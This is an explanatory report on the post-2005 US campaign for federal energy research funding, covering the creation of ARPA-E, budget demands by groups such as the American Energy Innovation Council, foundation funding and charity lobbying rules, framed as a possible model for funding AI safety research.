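# Campaigning for public energy research budgets: the US effort after 2005, the creation of ARPA-E, and its use as a model for AI safety

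## Why energy research depends on public budgets

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) is a small agency inside the US Department of Energy (DOE) that funds energy technology too risky for most private investors. It was one result of a wider effort, from 2005 on, by scientific advisers, business leaders and foundations to get the federal government to spend far more on clean energy research. The energy research budget they wanted to increase includes federal spending on research, development and demonstration (building a first plant or machine at working scale to prove that it runs). Their effort is a possible model for people who want public money for AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

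Energy companies fund their own research, but advocates of public funding argue that companies alone will do too little of it, and that the shortfall is worse for clean technology than for most other kinds.

### Two market failures

Clean energy research is subject to two market failures, cases where prices lead people to produce more or less of something than is good for society.

One market failure concerns knowledge. A company that develops a better solar cell bears the whole cost of the work, but its rivals learn from the result, and competition pushes the price below what the cell is worth to buyers. Patents only partly protect the inventor. In *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) conclude that an innovator captures only a fraction of the benefit to society, sometimes a very small one. The other market failure concerns pollution. The owner of a coal plant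 pays for coal and labour but not for the harm the smoke does, so coal power is priced too low, and the maker of a cleaner machine cannot charge anyone for the harm it prevents.

Suppose a new battery costs $100 million to develop and is worth $250 million to the country. Rivals who copy the idea gain $70 million of that, customers gain $60 million, and $50 million is avoided pollution damage. The inventor would get only the remaining $70 million and so drops the project, although the country would have come out $150 million ahead. A tax on pollution would make customers willing to pay more for the battery, but copying and competition would take some of the extra revenue. If the inventor kept $20 million of it, the project would still lose $10 million, and a research grant of slightly more than that would make it profitable. Without the tax, the grant would have to exceed $30 million.

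Jaffe and colleagues therefore conclude that pollution-reducing technology is "doubly underprovided by markets". They still regard a price or limit on emissions as the most important single policy, and they warn that research spending becomes expensive when a government uses it as a substitute. An economist writing in Grist cites several modelling studies in which a carbon price combined with research support cost less than either one alone. In 2005 the United States had no federal limit or price on carbon dioxide, so it had to rely on research funding more than the theory supports.

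One objection to public funding is that companies racing for the same invention can duplicate one another's work, which in principle could mean too much research. Jaffe and colleagues accept this reasoning but point to evidence that society's return on research is well above the investor's own. Many economists also distrust officials who choose particular technologies to support. One reply is that clean air is a public good, so the government is in effect the customer for it, as it is for defence. This justifies a government energy research programme but doesn't ensure that officials will choose well within it.

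### Why private investors hold back

Energy technology also puts investors off because it develops slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Department of Energy* (2006) that DOE and its industrial partners had cut the cost of wind power by more than 80 per cent. This took 29 years, which is longer than a patent lasts.

Plants are also expensive, especially the first of a new kind. Coal gasification plants, which turn coal into gas before burning it to make pollution easier to remove, cost about 20 per cent more to build than ordinary coal plants, and investors saw them as riskier. *Advanced Energy Technologies* (Gaffigan 2008), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that the nuclear industry expected new reactors to cost between $4 billion and $6 billion each, about twice as much as comparable coal plants. A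 reactor developer can't test its product on a few customers and change it the next week, as a software company can.

New energy technologies also have to compete on price. A new drug may treat a disease that no older drug does, so its maker can charge more for it, but electricity from a solar panel runs a refrigerator no better than electricity from coal. Solar therefore has to be cheap enough to compete with an industry that has had a century to bring its costs down. Solar power cost about 18 to 23 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2005, and DOE hoped to reach 5 to 10 cents by 2015. Competing fuels can also get cheaper. When crude oil prices fell in the mid-1980s, GAO notes, US energy companies cut their investment in alternatives.

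The developer of a technology knows its prospects better than any lender does, so lenders ask for a higher return to cover risks they cannot assess. Many companies run out of money in the "valley of death", the stage between a working prototype and a commercial product.

Kammen and Nemet (2005), in *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*, found that US companies halved their investment in energy research between 1991 and 2003. Energy companies spent more on research than drug companies in the early 1980s, but by 2005 drug companies were spending ten times as much as energy companies.

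A high price is not in itself a market failure. If a technology is worse value than coal even after counting the pollution, investors and taxpayers are both right to turn it down. Slow development and high capital costs strengthen the case for public money where they make the two market failures worse. For example, slow development can give rivals time to learn from an invention before the inventor has earned anything back, and high capital costs can mean that an investor must bet billions on whether a future Congress will put a price on carbon.

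### How Congress funds a research programme

Congress funds public research through a yearly procedure that can fail at several points. It first passes an authorisation, which creates a programme and permits spending on it up to a stated level. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* explains that an authorisation by itself provides no funding. The money comes from a separate law, an appropriation, for a given fiscal year, which starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

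The example below is an invented DOE programme on storing heat, in its first year, fiscal 2006. Congress has already passed a law that creates the programme and authorises up to $100 million a year for it. The calendar follows the National Science Foundation's guide *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*, but the sums are made up.

- **July 2004.** The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that compiles the President's budget, sends DOE guidance on priorities and totals. DOE asks for $60 million for heat storage. The budget office has the final decision and allows $40 million.
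- **February 2005.** The President sends Congress a budget request with the $40 million in it. The request does not bind Congress.
- **Spring and early summer.** The House and Senate appropriations committees each have 12 subcommittees, one for each regular spending bill. The subcommittees that cover energy hold hearings and draft their bills. The House committee approves $30 million, the Senate committee $70 million.
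- **Summer and autumn.** Each chamber debates and passes its bill. Negotiators settle on $50 million, both chambers vote again, and the President signs.

The programme now has $50 million, $10 million more than the President asked for and half of what the authorisation allows. If Congress misses the 1 October deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually continues the previous year's funding. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (2023) describes such measures as common in recent practice. They are awkward for a new programme because it has no previous funding to continue.

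The actual figures for DOE's Office of Science in the same year moved in a similar way, though by smaller proportions. The President requested $3.463 billion, less than the year before. The House voted $3.666 billion and the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $3.703 billion. The law that the President signed in November 2005, nearly two months into the fiscal year, provided $3.63 billion, about $170 million more than he had requested, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows US technology policy. Congress can protect a budget that the White House wants to cut, but it has to do so again the next year, so a technology that takes 29 years to mature needs Congress to approve its funding every year for almost three decades.

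### Who funded energy research in 2005

Congress created the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977 to bring together the government's scattered energy programmes. Most of its money goes to purposes other than energy. Of the $23.9 billion that Congress appropriated for 2005, $9.2 billion went to nuclear security, mainly weapons, and $7.8 billion to environmental work, mostly cleaning up contaminated sites. These figures and the ones that follow come from DOE's *FY 2006 Control Table by Organization*.

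The Office of Science, which funds basic research and large facilities open to outside scientists, had $3.6 billion. Its biggest programme, basic energy sciences, received $1.1 billion and covers fields such as materials research that may one day help energy technology. Roughly another $1.1 billion went to high energy and nuclear physics, which have little to do with generating power.

Four applied offices, which work on particular technologies, received a total of $2.5 billion: $1.25 billion for energy efficiency and renewable energy, $640 million for fossil energy, $486 million for nuclear energy, and $119 million for electricity transmission and distribution. Not all of this money funded research. The efficiency office's total included $309 million for insulating homes and working with state governments, and the fossil office's included the upkeep of the national oil reserve.

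The national laboratories carry out much of the work. Contractors run most of them, as Battelle does at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, and the offices just described provide most of the laboratories' money. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2005) lists this funding by site. The Albany Research Center, for example, received money for coal research from the fossil office's budget. Universities and companies also receive grants and contracts. An applied office that wanted to try something new in 2005 therefore had to fund it from a budget that laboratories and existing programmes already depended on.

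### The fall from the peak

Federal energy research grew out of the oil crisis. Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, and federal spending on energy research tripled between 1974 and 1980 before falling. The size of the drop depends on what is counted, and the three main series differ considerably. All three adjust for inflation, but each uses its own base year. They come from GAO's 2006 review, the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018), and Dooley's *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D* (2008), a study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

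| Series | What it counts | Dollars of | High point | Later level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | DOE renewable, fossil and nuclear research, with demonstration; no efficiency or Office of Science | 2005 | $5.5bn (1978) | $793m (2005) |
| Congressional Research Service | DOE technology research, with efficiency and fusion; demonstration not shown separately | 2016 | $8.6bn (1979) | about $2.0bn a year (late 1990s) |
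| Dooley | All federal energy research, with demonstration and basic energy science | 2005 | $7.47bn (1980) | $3.15bn (1988) |

GAO's series for federal energy research funding falls by more than 85 per cent, and Dooley's by a little under 60. Much of the gap comes from basic science, which Dooley's series includes and which kept growing while the applied programmes shrank. By Dooley's count, basic science made up about a fifth of federal energy research in 1980 and nearly three fifths in some years after 1996. GAO's series covers only some of the applied programmes, so advocates who quote the 85 per cent figure are describing only those. Even on the broadest measure, energy's share of all federal research money fell from more than 10 per cent between 1977 and 1981 to about 1 per cent from the mid-1990s.

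Funding in GAO's series reached its low in 1998, when nuclear energy research received nothing, and had recovered somewhat by 2005. But Kammen and Nemet reported that the 2005 budget cut energy research by 11 per cent from the year before.

Federal energy research budgets fell partly because oil was cheap and partly because the Reagan administration believed the government should step in only where markets would not deliver a technology in reasonable time. In the 1980s the federal government shut down the costliest projects of the crisis years. These included the breeder reactor, designed to make more nuclear fuel than it used, on which nearly $16 billion in 2005 dollars had been spent. But American politics cannot fully explain the cuts, because Margolis and Kammen (1999) found in *Underinvestment* that funding for energy technology had declined across the industrial world over two decades.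 Public budgets had fallen with the oil price, just as private ones had, although under the market-failure argument public money should have filled the gap.

How much the country lost from lower research spending was open to dispute. Kammen and Nemet showed that energy patents had declined along with spending, but falling oil prices could have depressed both. Sceptics could also cite Gaffigan, who told Congress that DOE had spent $57.5 billion on renewable, fossil and nuclear research over 30 years while fossil fuels' share of the nation's energy fell only from 93 to 85 per cent. However, a 2001 National Academy of Sciences review, cited by Dooley, judged that DOE's efficiency and fossil programmes had returned more to the economy than they cost. DOE funded both breeder reactors and wind power, and the record supports spending on energy research more clearly than it supports any particular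 way of choosing projects.

In 2005, a National Academies committee proposed a new kind of energy agency in the report *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*. Congress authorised ARPA-E in August 2007 but gave it no money until 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency*. In 2010, Bill Gates and other business leaders formed the American Energy Innovation Council, which called for $16 billion a year in federal energy research spending. ARPA-E already existed by then, so the council did not help create it, though it may have influenced the agency's later budgets.

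## Deciding how much to ask for and who should ask

Advocates of a larger energy research budget had to choose a sum to request and find people Congress would listen to. Between 2004 and 2020 their targets ranged from $3.25 billion to $25 billion a year, partly because they counted different things and partly because nobody had a reliable way to work out the right amount.

### The main demands

The National Commission on Energy Policy, a private, bipartisan panel of 16 people, published *Ending the Energy Stalemate* in 2004. Its members included the head of the power company Exelon, a recent chairman of the oil company ConocoPhillips, the president of the United Steelworkers and a lawyer from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. They proposed doubling federal spending on energy research, development and demonstration between 2005 and 2010, after inflation. Their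 sample budget would have raised spending on applied programmes from $1.7 billion in fiscal 2004 to $3.25 billion in 2010. They based it on needs they had found in particular fields, such as storing carbon dioxide underground, and on a 1997 review by the President's science advisers. They conceded that "no completely convincing analysis is possible" to show that doubling was exactly right.

Three reports proposed larger sums in 2010. In June the American Energy Innovation Council (AEIC) asked for $16 billion a year in *A Business Plan for America's Energy Future*. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of leading scientists and engineers, recommended the same sum in November in *Accelerating the Pace of Change in Energy Technologies*. *Post-Partisan Power*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, proposed $25 billion a year. It was written by scholars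 from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the more liberal Brookings Institution and the Breakthrough Institute itself, which favours technology over regulation as a climate policy.

A year later, *Transforming U.S. Energy Innovation*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed a lower figure, $10 billion. In 2020, Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *Energizing America*. It proposed roughly tripling the budget to $25 billion within five years, according to Axios' *The case for energy tech investment* (2020).

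| Date | Who asked | Yearly sum | Level at the time | Basis for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | National Commission on Energy Policy | $3.25bn by 2010 | $1.7bn | Needs of particular fields; earlier expert reviews |
| June 2010 | American Energy Innovation Council | $16bn | about $5bn | Other industries and countries; projected technology costs |
| November 2010 | PCAST | $16bn | about $6bn, by subtraction | Same total and same division as the AEIC's |
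| 2010 | Breakthrough Institute and two other think tanks | $25bn | about $4bn | Comparison with medical and military research |
| 2011 | Belfer Center | $10bn | about $5bn | Modelling of what extra spending would achieve |
| 2020 | Center on Global Energy Policy and ITIF | $25bn by 2025 | under $9bn | Plan by programme; comparison with health and defence |

The levels in the fourth column differ so much because each group included different things in its budget. The national commission left out basic science and listed separately the incentives for early buyers of new technology, which it wanted to raise from $0.6 billion to $2 billion. The AEIC counted basic energy science, and both it and PCAST included $4 billion a year for getting new technology into use.

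The two demands for $16 billion weren't independent estimates, because some of the same people worked on both. Ernest Moniz, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Maxine Savitz, a former Honeywell manager, co-chaired the PCAST working group on energy. Savitz also chaired the AEIC's technical review committee, and Moniz sat on it. John Holdren, who co-chaired PCAST, had co-chaired the national commission in 2004. A member of Congress who saw business leaders and the President's scientists arrive at the same number within five months might still have taken the agreement as confirmation.

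### How the AEIC reached $16 billion

The AEIC started from the DOE programmes that it counted as energy research and set a target for each to reach in five years. The figures below are in billions of 2005 dollars.

| Programme | 2010 | Target | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic energy science | 1.47 | 2.6 | 1.8 times |
| Nuclear fission | 0.46 | 1.0 | 2.2 times |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.38 | 0.4 | almost none |
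| Energy efficiency | 0.84 | 2.1 | 2.5 times |
| Renewables | 0.89 | 2.4 | 2.7 times |
| Fossil energy | 0.58 | 1.3 | 2.3 times |
| Electricity grid and storage | 0.14 | 1.2 | 8.4 times |
| ARPA-E | 0 (living on stimulus money) | 1.0 | new |
| **Research programmes together** | **4.77** | **12.0** | **2.5 times** |
| New Energy Challenge Program | none | 2.0 | new |
| Clean Energy Deployment Administration | none | 2.0 | new |
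| **Total** | **4.77** | **16.0** | **3.4 times** |

The council described this as roughly tripling the budget, but the research programmes would have grown two and a half times. The other $4 billion would have gone to two new bodies. The New Energy Challenge Program, a public corporation, would have built the first commercial-scale plants of a new kind, and the Clean Energy Deployment Administration, a public lender, would have helped new technology reach the market. The council used the last D in "RD&D" to mean deployment, while most other groups used it to mean demonstration.

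The AEIC's target of $12 billion a year was less ambitious than it sounded. The economic stimulus law of 2009 had added $6.8 billion to the regular $4.6 billion budget for the same research programmes, which brought them close to the target for one year.

To justify the total, the council compared energy with other industries, compared the United States with other countries, and projected what several important technologies would cost to develop. It said all three methods gave roughly the same sum.

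By the council's figures, drug companies spent 18.7 per cent of their sales on research, computer and electronics companies 7.9 per cent, carmakers 2.4 per cent, and energy companies 0.3 per cent. Americans spent about $1 trillion a year on energy, so matching the carmakers' share would have taken $24 billion and matching the drug companies' $187 billion. The $16 billion the council asked for was about 1.5 per cent of sales, a smaller share than in any other industry on its list. The comparison also measures a target for public spending against what companies in other industries spend of their own money.

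Energy looks especially bad when industries are compared by research spending as a share of sales, because so much of what it sells is fuel. The National Commission on Energy Policy had found that makers of electricity-generating equipment, the part of the industry most like a technology business, spent about 4 per cent of sales on research, more than the carmakers in the AEIC's chart. Despite this, the comparison was popular with advocates. Kammen and Nemet used it in 2005, and ITIF (2020) was still using it, with 0.5 per cent for energy and 14.2 per cent for drugs.

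John Doerr, a venture capitalist on the council, made a similar comparison with public medical research. He wrote that medical research received $30 billion a year, nearly 8 per cent of the "national health budget", while energy research received half a per cent of what the country spent on energy. But the 8 per cent is a share of the health line in the federal budget, which excludes Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Medical research was a little over 1 per cent of all public and private spending on health, which was about $2.6 trillion in 2010. The gap between medicine and energy was therefore about twofold rather than sixteenfold. Closing it would have taken around $12 billion a year, which happens to be what the council wanted for research.

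The council's chart of federal research spending has a different weakness, because its energy figure is well under half of the roughly $5 billion that the council used as its own starting point. The chart shows $77.3 billion for defence, $27.7 billion for health and $1.8 billion for energy in 2007. According to an endnote, the energy figure follows a strict definition from the National Science Foundation. With $5 billion for energy, health research was between five and six times the size of energy research instead of 15 times.

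A comparison with China gives a figure closer to the council's total. According to the American Institute of Physics, the AEIC's next report put China's public spending on energy research and deployment at 0.11 per cent of national output in 2008, against 0.03 per cent for the United States. With an economy of $14 trillion, the United States would have needed to spend about $15 billion to match China's share. However, a note in a later report by the American Energy Innovation Council (2020) explains that China's figure includes spending by state-owned companies. Much of the equivalent American spending is private.

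Only the technology projections are based on what the money would buy. The New Energy Challenge Program is the clearest example. A single advanced nuclear plant, or a coal plant that captures its carbon, can cost several billion dollars, so $20 billion over ten years would pay for only a handful unless private partners shared the cost. The council put its line-by-line reasoning for the other programmes in separate online notes.

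None of this is an estimate of returns. The council wrote that the benefits would "far outweigh the costs", but supported this by pointing out that the country spent $16 billion on imported oil every 16 days. That figure shows how expensive the problem was, but not how much oil the research would save.

The 2001 National Academy of Sciences review of past DOE programmes provided better evidence on returns. The national commission cited its finding that efficiency projects costing $1.7 billion had returned $30 billion to society. Those projects made up only about a fifth of DOE's efficiency research, so they may have been unusually good. The review also covered 70 per cent of fossil energy research and found that it had only broken even from 1978 to 2000, though it did better in the later years. Both results are averages over past projects, but someone deciding between $10 billion and $16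 billion needs to know what the extra $6 billion would achieve. The best projects would probably get money first under either budget.

The Harvard researchers tried to model the effect of extra spending. They concluded that returns might start to diminish above about $10 billion a year, the lowest of the totals proposed in 2010 or later. They also found that more research would not cut greenhouse gas emissions much without a substantial carbon price or strict clean energy standards. Their model depended on uncertain forecasts of how research changes costs, so it doesn't prove that the AEIC's $16 billion was too much. But it was the only attempt to model returns, and it supported a smaller budget than the AEIC's figure, which rests mostly on analogy.

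The AEIC also placed its request in the middle of earlier ones. Its report lists expert recommendations ranging from doubling the budget to increasing it tenfold, and a letter in which more than 30 Nobel laureates asked for $15 billion a year. This was useful for a campaign because a member of Congress could support the AEIC's $16 billion without going beyond what experts had already endorsed.

The request for $1 billion a year for ARPA-E had even less calculation behind it. The agency had received $400 million to cover 2009 and 2010, so the council was asking for five times its average yearly funding. The council based its case on the record of DARPA, the defence research agency on which Congress modelled ARPA-E, and on the number of applicants ARPA-E had turned away. In its first round the agency had funded 37 of 3,700 proposals. That 99 per cent rejection rate shows high demand for the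 money, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals deserved funding.

The American Energy Innovation Council kept asking for the same amounts. In *Catalyzing American Ingenuity* (2011), it complained that its recommendations "remain largely unfulfilled". It repeated its requests for $16 billion and $1 billion in 2015, as MIT Technology Review's *U.S. Commitment to Energy Research Still Insufficient, Say Business Leaders* reported, and again in *The Power of Innovation* (2017), where it added that ARPA-E needed at least $300 million. The original $16 billion was in 2005 dollars, equivalent to about $20 billion in 2017, so repeating the figure meant asking for less in real terms. The 2017 report also misplaces a decimal point, giving $6.4 billion of federal spending as 0.06 per cent of the nation's energy bill instead of about 0.6 per cent.

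By 2020 the council was asking Congress to triple energy innovation spending without naming a total, though it kept the $1 billion request for ARPA-E. The $25 billion target from *Energizing America* has also lasted. In November 2025 the organisation Clean Tomorrow published a follow-up asking for the same amount by 2030, according to PV Tech's *US DOE will need to invest US$25 billion in energy security* (2025). Its supporters said in Utility Dive that they based the sum on technology priorities, past spending and comparison with other countries, much as the AEIC had done 15 years earlier.

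### Why business leaders made the request

The AEIC had seven founding members:

- Norman Augustine, former chief executive of the arms maker Lockheed Martin
- Ursula Burns, chief executive of Xerox
- John Doerr, partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins
- Bill Gates, chairman of Microsoft
- Chad Holliday, chairman of Bank of America and former chief executive of the chemicals company DuPont
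- Jeff Immelt, chief executive of General Electric (GE)
- Tim Solso, chief executive of the engine maker Cummins

Augustine and Holliday had helped write the 2005 National Academies report that proposed ARPA-E. Two nonprofits, the Bipartisan Policy Center and the ClimateWorks Foundation, supplied the council's staff.

People this prominent could get meetings with political leaders. They planned to present their first report to President Obama and congressional leaders on the day they released it, according to 6abc's *Gates seeks more spending on clean energy research* (2010).

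The executives could also make one part of the argument better than scientists, who would be asking for money for their own field. The case for public money depends on the claim that companies will not pay for enough energy research, and the executives ran companies with large research budgets. Immelt wrote that GE's health care division had gone through half a dozen advances in technology since 1982, while energy technology had "hardly budged". He blamed the energy market, which rewards only low prices and reliable supply.

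The council's members stressed that most of them did not work mainly in energy, but several had something to gain. GE sold power equipment, Cummins had developed cleaner engines with DOE laboratories, and Doerr wrote that he and his partners expected clean energy to be the next great global industry. As the council grew, it moved closer to the energy business. By 2017 its ten active members included the heads of two electricity suppliers, Dominion Energy and Southern Company, and the executive chair of a third, PG&E. The utility executives knew more about power plants than the founders did, but it was harder for them to claim to be disinterested.

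*Post-Partisan Power*, by contrast, was written by members of an informal group of conservatives, centrists and liberals who had met regularly in Washington for more than a year, as a participant recalled in the Washington Examiner's *Power Surge*. They could show that people who disagreed about climate change still agreed about research, but none of them ran a company that did research.

The AEIC made its case first on economic grounds. Its 2010 mission statement mentions growth, jobs and American leadership in energy technology, but not climate. The report lists the consequences of inaction as lost competitiveness, oil price shocks, threats to national security and environmental damage, in that order. In *Testimony for the House Committee on Science and Technology*, Holliday (2010) kept to the same themes and told members that the country was spending about $1 billion a day on foreign oil.

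This gave politicians who doubted climate science, or whose voters did, other reasons to support the budget. The Senate was still considering a climate bill when the report came out, and the council hoped its own recommendations "need not inspire a partisan battle". Several members said more about climate when they wrote under their own names. Gates called for an 80 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, and Doerr wanted a price on carbon.

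The drawback of this framing was that the council left a carbon price out of its five recommendations. It wrote that clean technology needed a large and lasting market and that the country "cannot succeed without it". But it mentioned a price or cap on carbon dioxide only as one of several policies that might create such a market, alongside clean energy quotas and performance standards. Holliday gave the committee the same list. A member of Congress could therefore support all five recommendations and still vote against limiting emissions.

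That omission also removed the best source of money for the $16 billion. The AEIC suggested using the first $16 billion a year from the sale of emission permits, if the country began selling them. The national commission had planned its whole package around permit sales, which it expected to raise $36 billion over ten years. PCAST wanted $10 billion of its $16 billion to come from new revenue because it doubted that Congress would appropriate so much. Without a carbon price, advocates had to find another charge or compete with every other programme for ordinary appropriations. The AEIC suggested alternatives, such as a small fee on electricity sales or cuts to fossil fuel subsidies, but each would have met its own opposition.

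An argument based on competitiveness and security also justifies research into any profitable or home-produced fuel. The American Energy Innovation Council's mission changed from developing "clean energy technologies" in 2010 to developing "world-changing energy technologies" by 2017. Its 2017 report lists abundant natural gas among the welcome changes since 2010. Gas served most of the council's stated goals by making the country less dependent on foreign energy and replacing some coal, but it is still a fossil fuel. The 2020 report put climate change back in its opening sentence, next to economic competitiveness.

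### Research first or deployment first

Some critics thought calls for breakthroughs did harm by drawing effort away from limiting emissions and installing existing clean technology. One was Joseph Romm, a physicist and former DOE official who became a prominent climate blogger.

The advocates' own reports provide some of the best support for this view. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so avoiding a ton now is better than promising to avoid one later. PCAST estimated that a new energy system typically takes half a century to go from early development to wide use. Gates allowed 10 to 20 years for research and at least another 20 to build the new infrastructure. A technology that scientists began work on in 2010 might therefore do little to reduce emissions before 2050.

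Installing existing technology also makes it cheaper. The AEIC reported that the cost of solar modules had fallen by about 22 per cent each time total production doubled. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 today would cost about $29 after five doublings, when total production would be 32 times what it is now. The council also said that state rules requiring utilities to buy renewable power had created the market that brought wind power down from 40 cents per kilowatt-hour to 8.

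The critics worried that politicians would substitute research for regulation, since they can vote for research without raising anyone's energy bill. Advocates did propose such a substitution at least once. According to CleanTechies, *Post-Partisan Power* suggested that lawmakers drop cap-and-trade, the system of emission limits and tradable permits that the Senate had been considering. But the report was written after the cap-and-trade bill had failed, so it can't have caused the bill's defeat.

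The Breakthrough Institute replied that renewable technology was too expensive and too hard to expand to meet the country's needs, let alone those of a growing world population. It argued that voters would not accept a carbon price high enough to close the price gap, so governments had to make clean energy cheap instead of making fossil fuels expensive. In *The Investment Consensus*, Nordhaus, Shellenberger and colleagues (2007) had already argued from a review of the literature that experts agreed on the need for large public investment in energy innovation. That is compatible with the critics' position, because an expert can want both more research and a carbon limit.

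Most of the other advocates wanted both research funding and policies to bring new technologies into use. The national commission's report proposed a cap on emissions as well as a research budget, and said the largest shortfall might lie between demonstrating a technology and making it competitive. The AEIC wrote that "innovation without implementation has no value". Even *Post-Partisan Power* included a very low carbon price to help pay for research, and proposed using military purchasing and redesigned subsidies to create early markets. The dispute was therefore mainly about which policy deserved Congress's limited attention.

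Later events supported the critics on solar power and batteries, and contradicted the Breakthrough Institute's prediction that mandates and subsidies would not deliver the necessary innovation. The prices of solar modules and lithium-ion battery packs each fell by roughly 90 per cent during the 2010s. Both were already on sale in 2010, and they became cheap as manufacturers expanded to supply markets that subsidies and mandates had helped to create in Europe, China and the United States. Federal energy research spending was only $6.4 billion in 2016 by the AEIC's own count, so prices fell without the $16 billion.

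The research advocates can answer that manufacturers had a technology to scale up only because governments and companies had paid for decades of earlier work. The learning curve doesn't show how much credit research and manufacturing each deserve, because laboratories kept improving solar cells while factories built more of them, and the 22 per cent reflects both. Prices also fell without a national carbon price in the United States, which fits the Breakthrough Institute's view that clean energy could advance without one.

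Solar panels and batteries are also unusually likely to get cheaper as more are deployed. Factories make them by the million, so engineers can try an improvement and see the result within months. A developer of nuclear reactors or carbon capture plants may build only one in a decade, so it can't count on costs falling the same way. The American Energy Innovation Council still argued in 2020 that some of the technologies needed to address climate change did not yet exist. But only three of its nine recommendations that year were about research and development, and the other six were about demonstration and deployment.

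## Paying for a campaign within lobbying law

Foundations paid for much of the campaign for larger energy research budgets. US tax law penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying, but they could still fund studies, staff and meetings with politicians. Breakthrough Energy, which Bill Gates founded, later paid for lobbying directly, though Gates also invested in energy companies that could win public money.

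### The foundations

The Hewlett Foundation set up the National Commission on Energy Policy in 2002 with the Pew Charitable Trusts, the MacArthur Foundation, the Packard Foundation and the Energy Foundation. According to Grist, the founding money was $10 million. These five sources overlapped, because the Energy Foundation passes money from large donors to groups working to change policy and, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Energy Foundation*, its donors have included the other four.

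The commission later became part of the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC), a Washington nonprofit that four former Senate majority leaders founded in 2007, and the Hewlett Foundation kept funding it. Hewlett's *Bipartisan Policy Center* grant pages include nine awards, totaling $17.2 million, to the commission, the BPC's energy work or the BPC as a whole. The MacArthur Foundation's *National Commission on Energy Policy* page and the Doris Duke Foundation each list one more award.

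| Date | Funder | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | MacArthur Foundation | $500,000 over three years | General operations of the commission |
| October 2002 | Hewlett Foundation | $2m | General support |
| January 2007 | Doris Duke Foundation | $490,000 over 18 months | The commission's work on low-carbon technologies |
| December 2008 | Hewlett Foundation | $2m | General support for the BPC and the commission |
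| August 2009 | Hewlett Foundation | $6.288m | Analysis of federal climate policy; the commission |
| November 2010 | Hewlett Foundation | $2m | The commission |
| November 2012 | Hewlett Foundation | $1.5m | The BPC's energy project |
| November 2013 | Hewlett Foundation | $1m | The same |
| September 2014 | Hewlett Foundation | $1.25m | The same |
| August 2017 | Hewlett Foundation | $150,000 | Energy innovation work with the AEIC |
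| October 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $1m | The BPC's energy programme |

Hewlett files the October 2002 grant under the BPC, which didn't exist yet, so the money presumably went to the commission.

The AEIC's cost is harder to establish. Holliday told Congress in 2010 that the BPC and the ClimateWorks Foundation both funded and staffed the council, but he gave no sum. By 2011 the AEIC's *Catalyzing Ingenuity Acknowledgements* named only the BPC as host and listed no donors. Only one grant in the table, for $150,000 in 2017, mentions the council. The $6.3 million grant went to the council's future host five months before the council's launch, but its stated purpose was climate policy, and the published entry doesn't show whether the council received any of it.

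The money paid for professional public relations as well as policy work. The Holmes Report, a trade publication, described how the two hosts launched the American Energy Innovation Council. They ran focus groups of Republicans and independents, who wanted a name containing "America", "Energy" and "Innovation". They then hired Widmeyer Communications to design the logo, make a video of each executive, organise the press conference and place adverts in the Washington Post and the Capitol Hill newspapers. The adverts said the country spent more on potato chips than on clean energy research.

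Hewlett's own aims went well beyond research budgets. According to the Hewlett Foundation's entry for November 2010, the commission would test legislative and regulatory strategies for "significant carbon reductions", and the 2012 entry mentions a carbon tax. Since the AEIC had the same host, a sceptical member of Congress could fairly have asked whether its research request was a first step towards carbon limits or taxes.

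Foundations and charities still sponsor this kind of work. In February 2026 the EFI Foundation, which Ernest Moniz founded after serving as energy secretary, published *DOE's 2025 in Review*, which covers what DOE did with its money that year. Kizer, Smith and colleagues (2026) thank Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, for sponsoring it. They don't give the sum, and they say the EFI Foundation alone is responsible for the content.

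### What counts as lobbying

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code covers two kinds of charitable organisation. A private foundation, such as Hewlett, usually gets its money from one family or company and gives it away. A public charity, such as the BPC, raises money from many sources and does most of its charitable work itself. Donors can deduct gifts to either from their taxable income. Public charities may do some lobbying, but a private foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a 20 per cent tax on that amount.

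The IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990) contains the regulations on direct and grass-roots lobbying by charities. A charity lobbies directly when it expresses a view on specific legislation to a member of Congress, a congressional employee or another official who helps to write laws. Asking a senator to give ARPA-E $1 billion in next year's appropriation counts, even if nobody has drafted a bill. Grass-roots lobbying means asking the public to press legislators, for example with an email that supports a bill and gives a senator's phone number. An advert that compares research spending with spending on potato chips is neither kind of lobbying if it mentions no legislation and doesn't ask anyone to call Congress.

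The most useful exception for research advocates covers nonpartisan analysis. A report can recommend a policy, such as a bigger budget, or even support a named bill, and still count as nonpartisan as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The charity can't send it only to people on one side of the question, and the report can't directly urge readers to contact legislators. A separate exception covers advice, including testimony, that a congressional committee has requested in writing.

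If a private foundation earmarks a grant for lobbying, the IRS treats the lobbying as the foundation's own. Otherwise a donor could take a tax deduction for a gift to a foundation and have the foundation pay someone else to lobby. The foundation can still give a public charity general support, and the charity can decide to spend part of it on lobbying. The foundation can also fund a project that includes some lobbying, provided its grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying costs. If a project costs $300,000 and $60,000 of that is for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $240,000.

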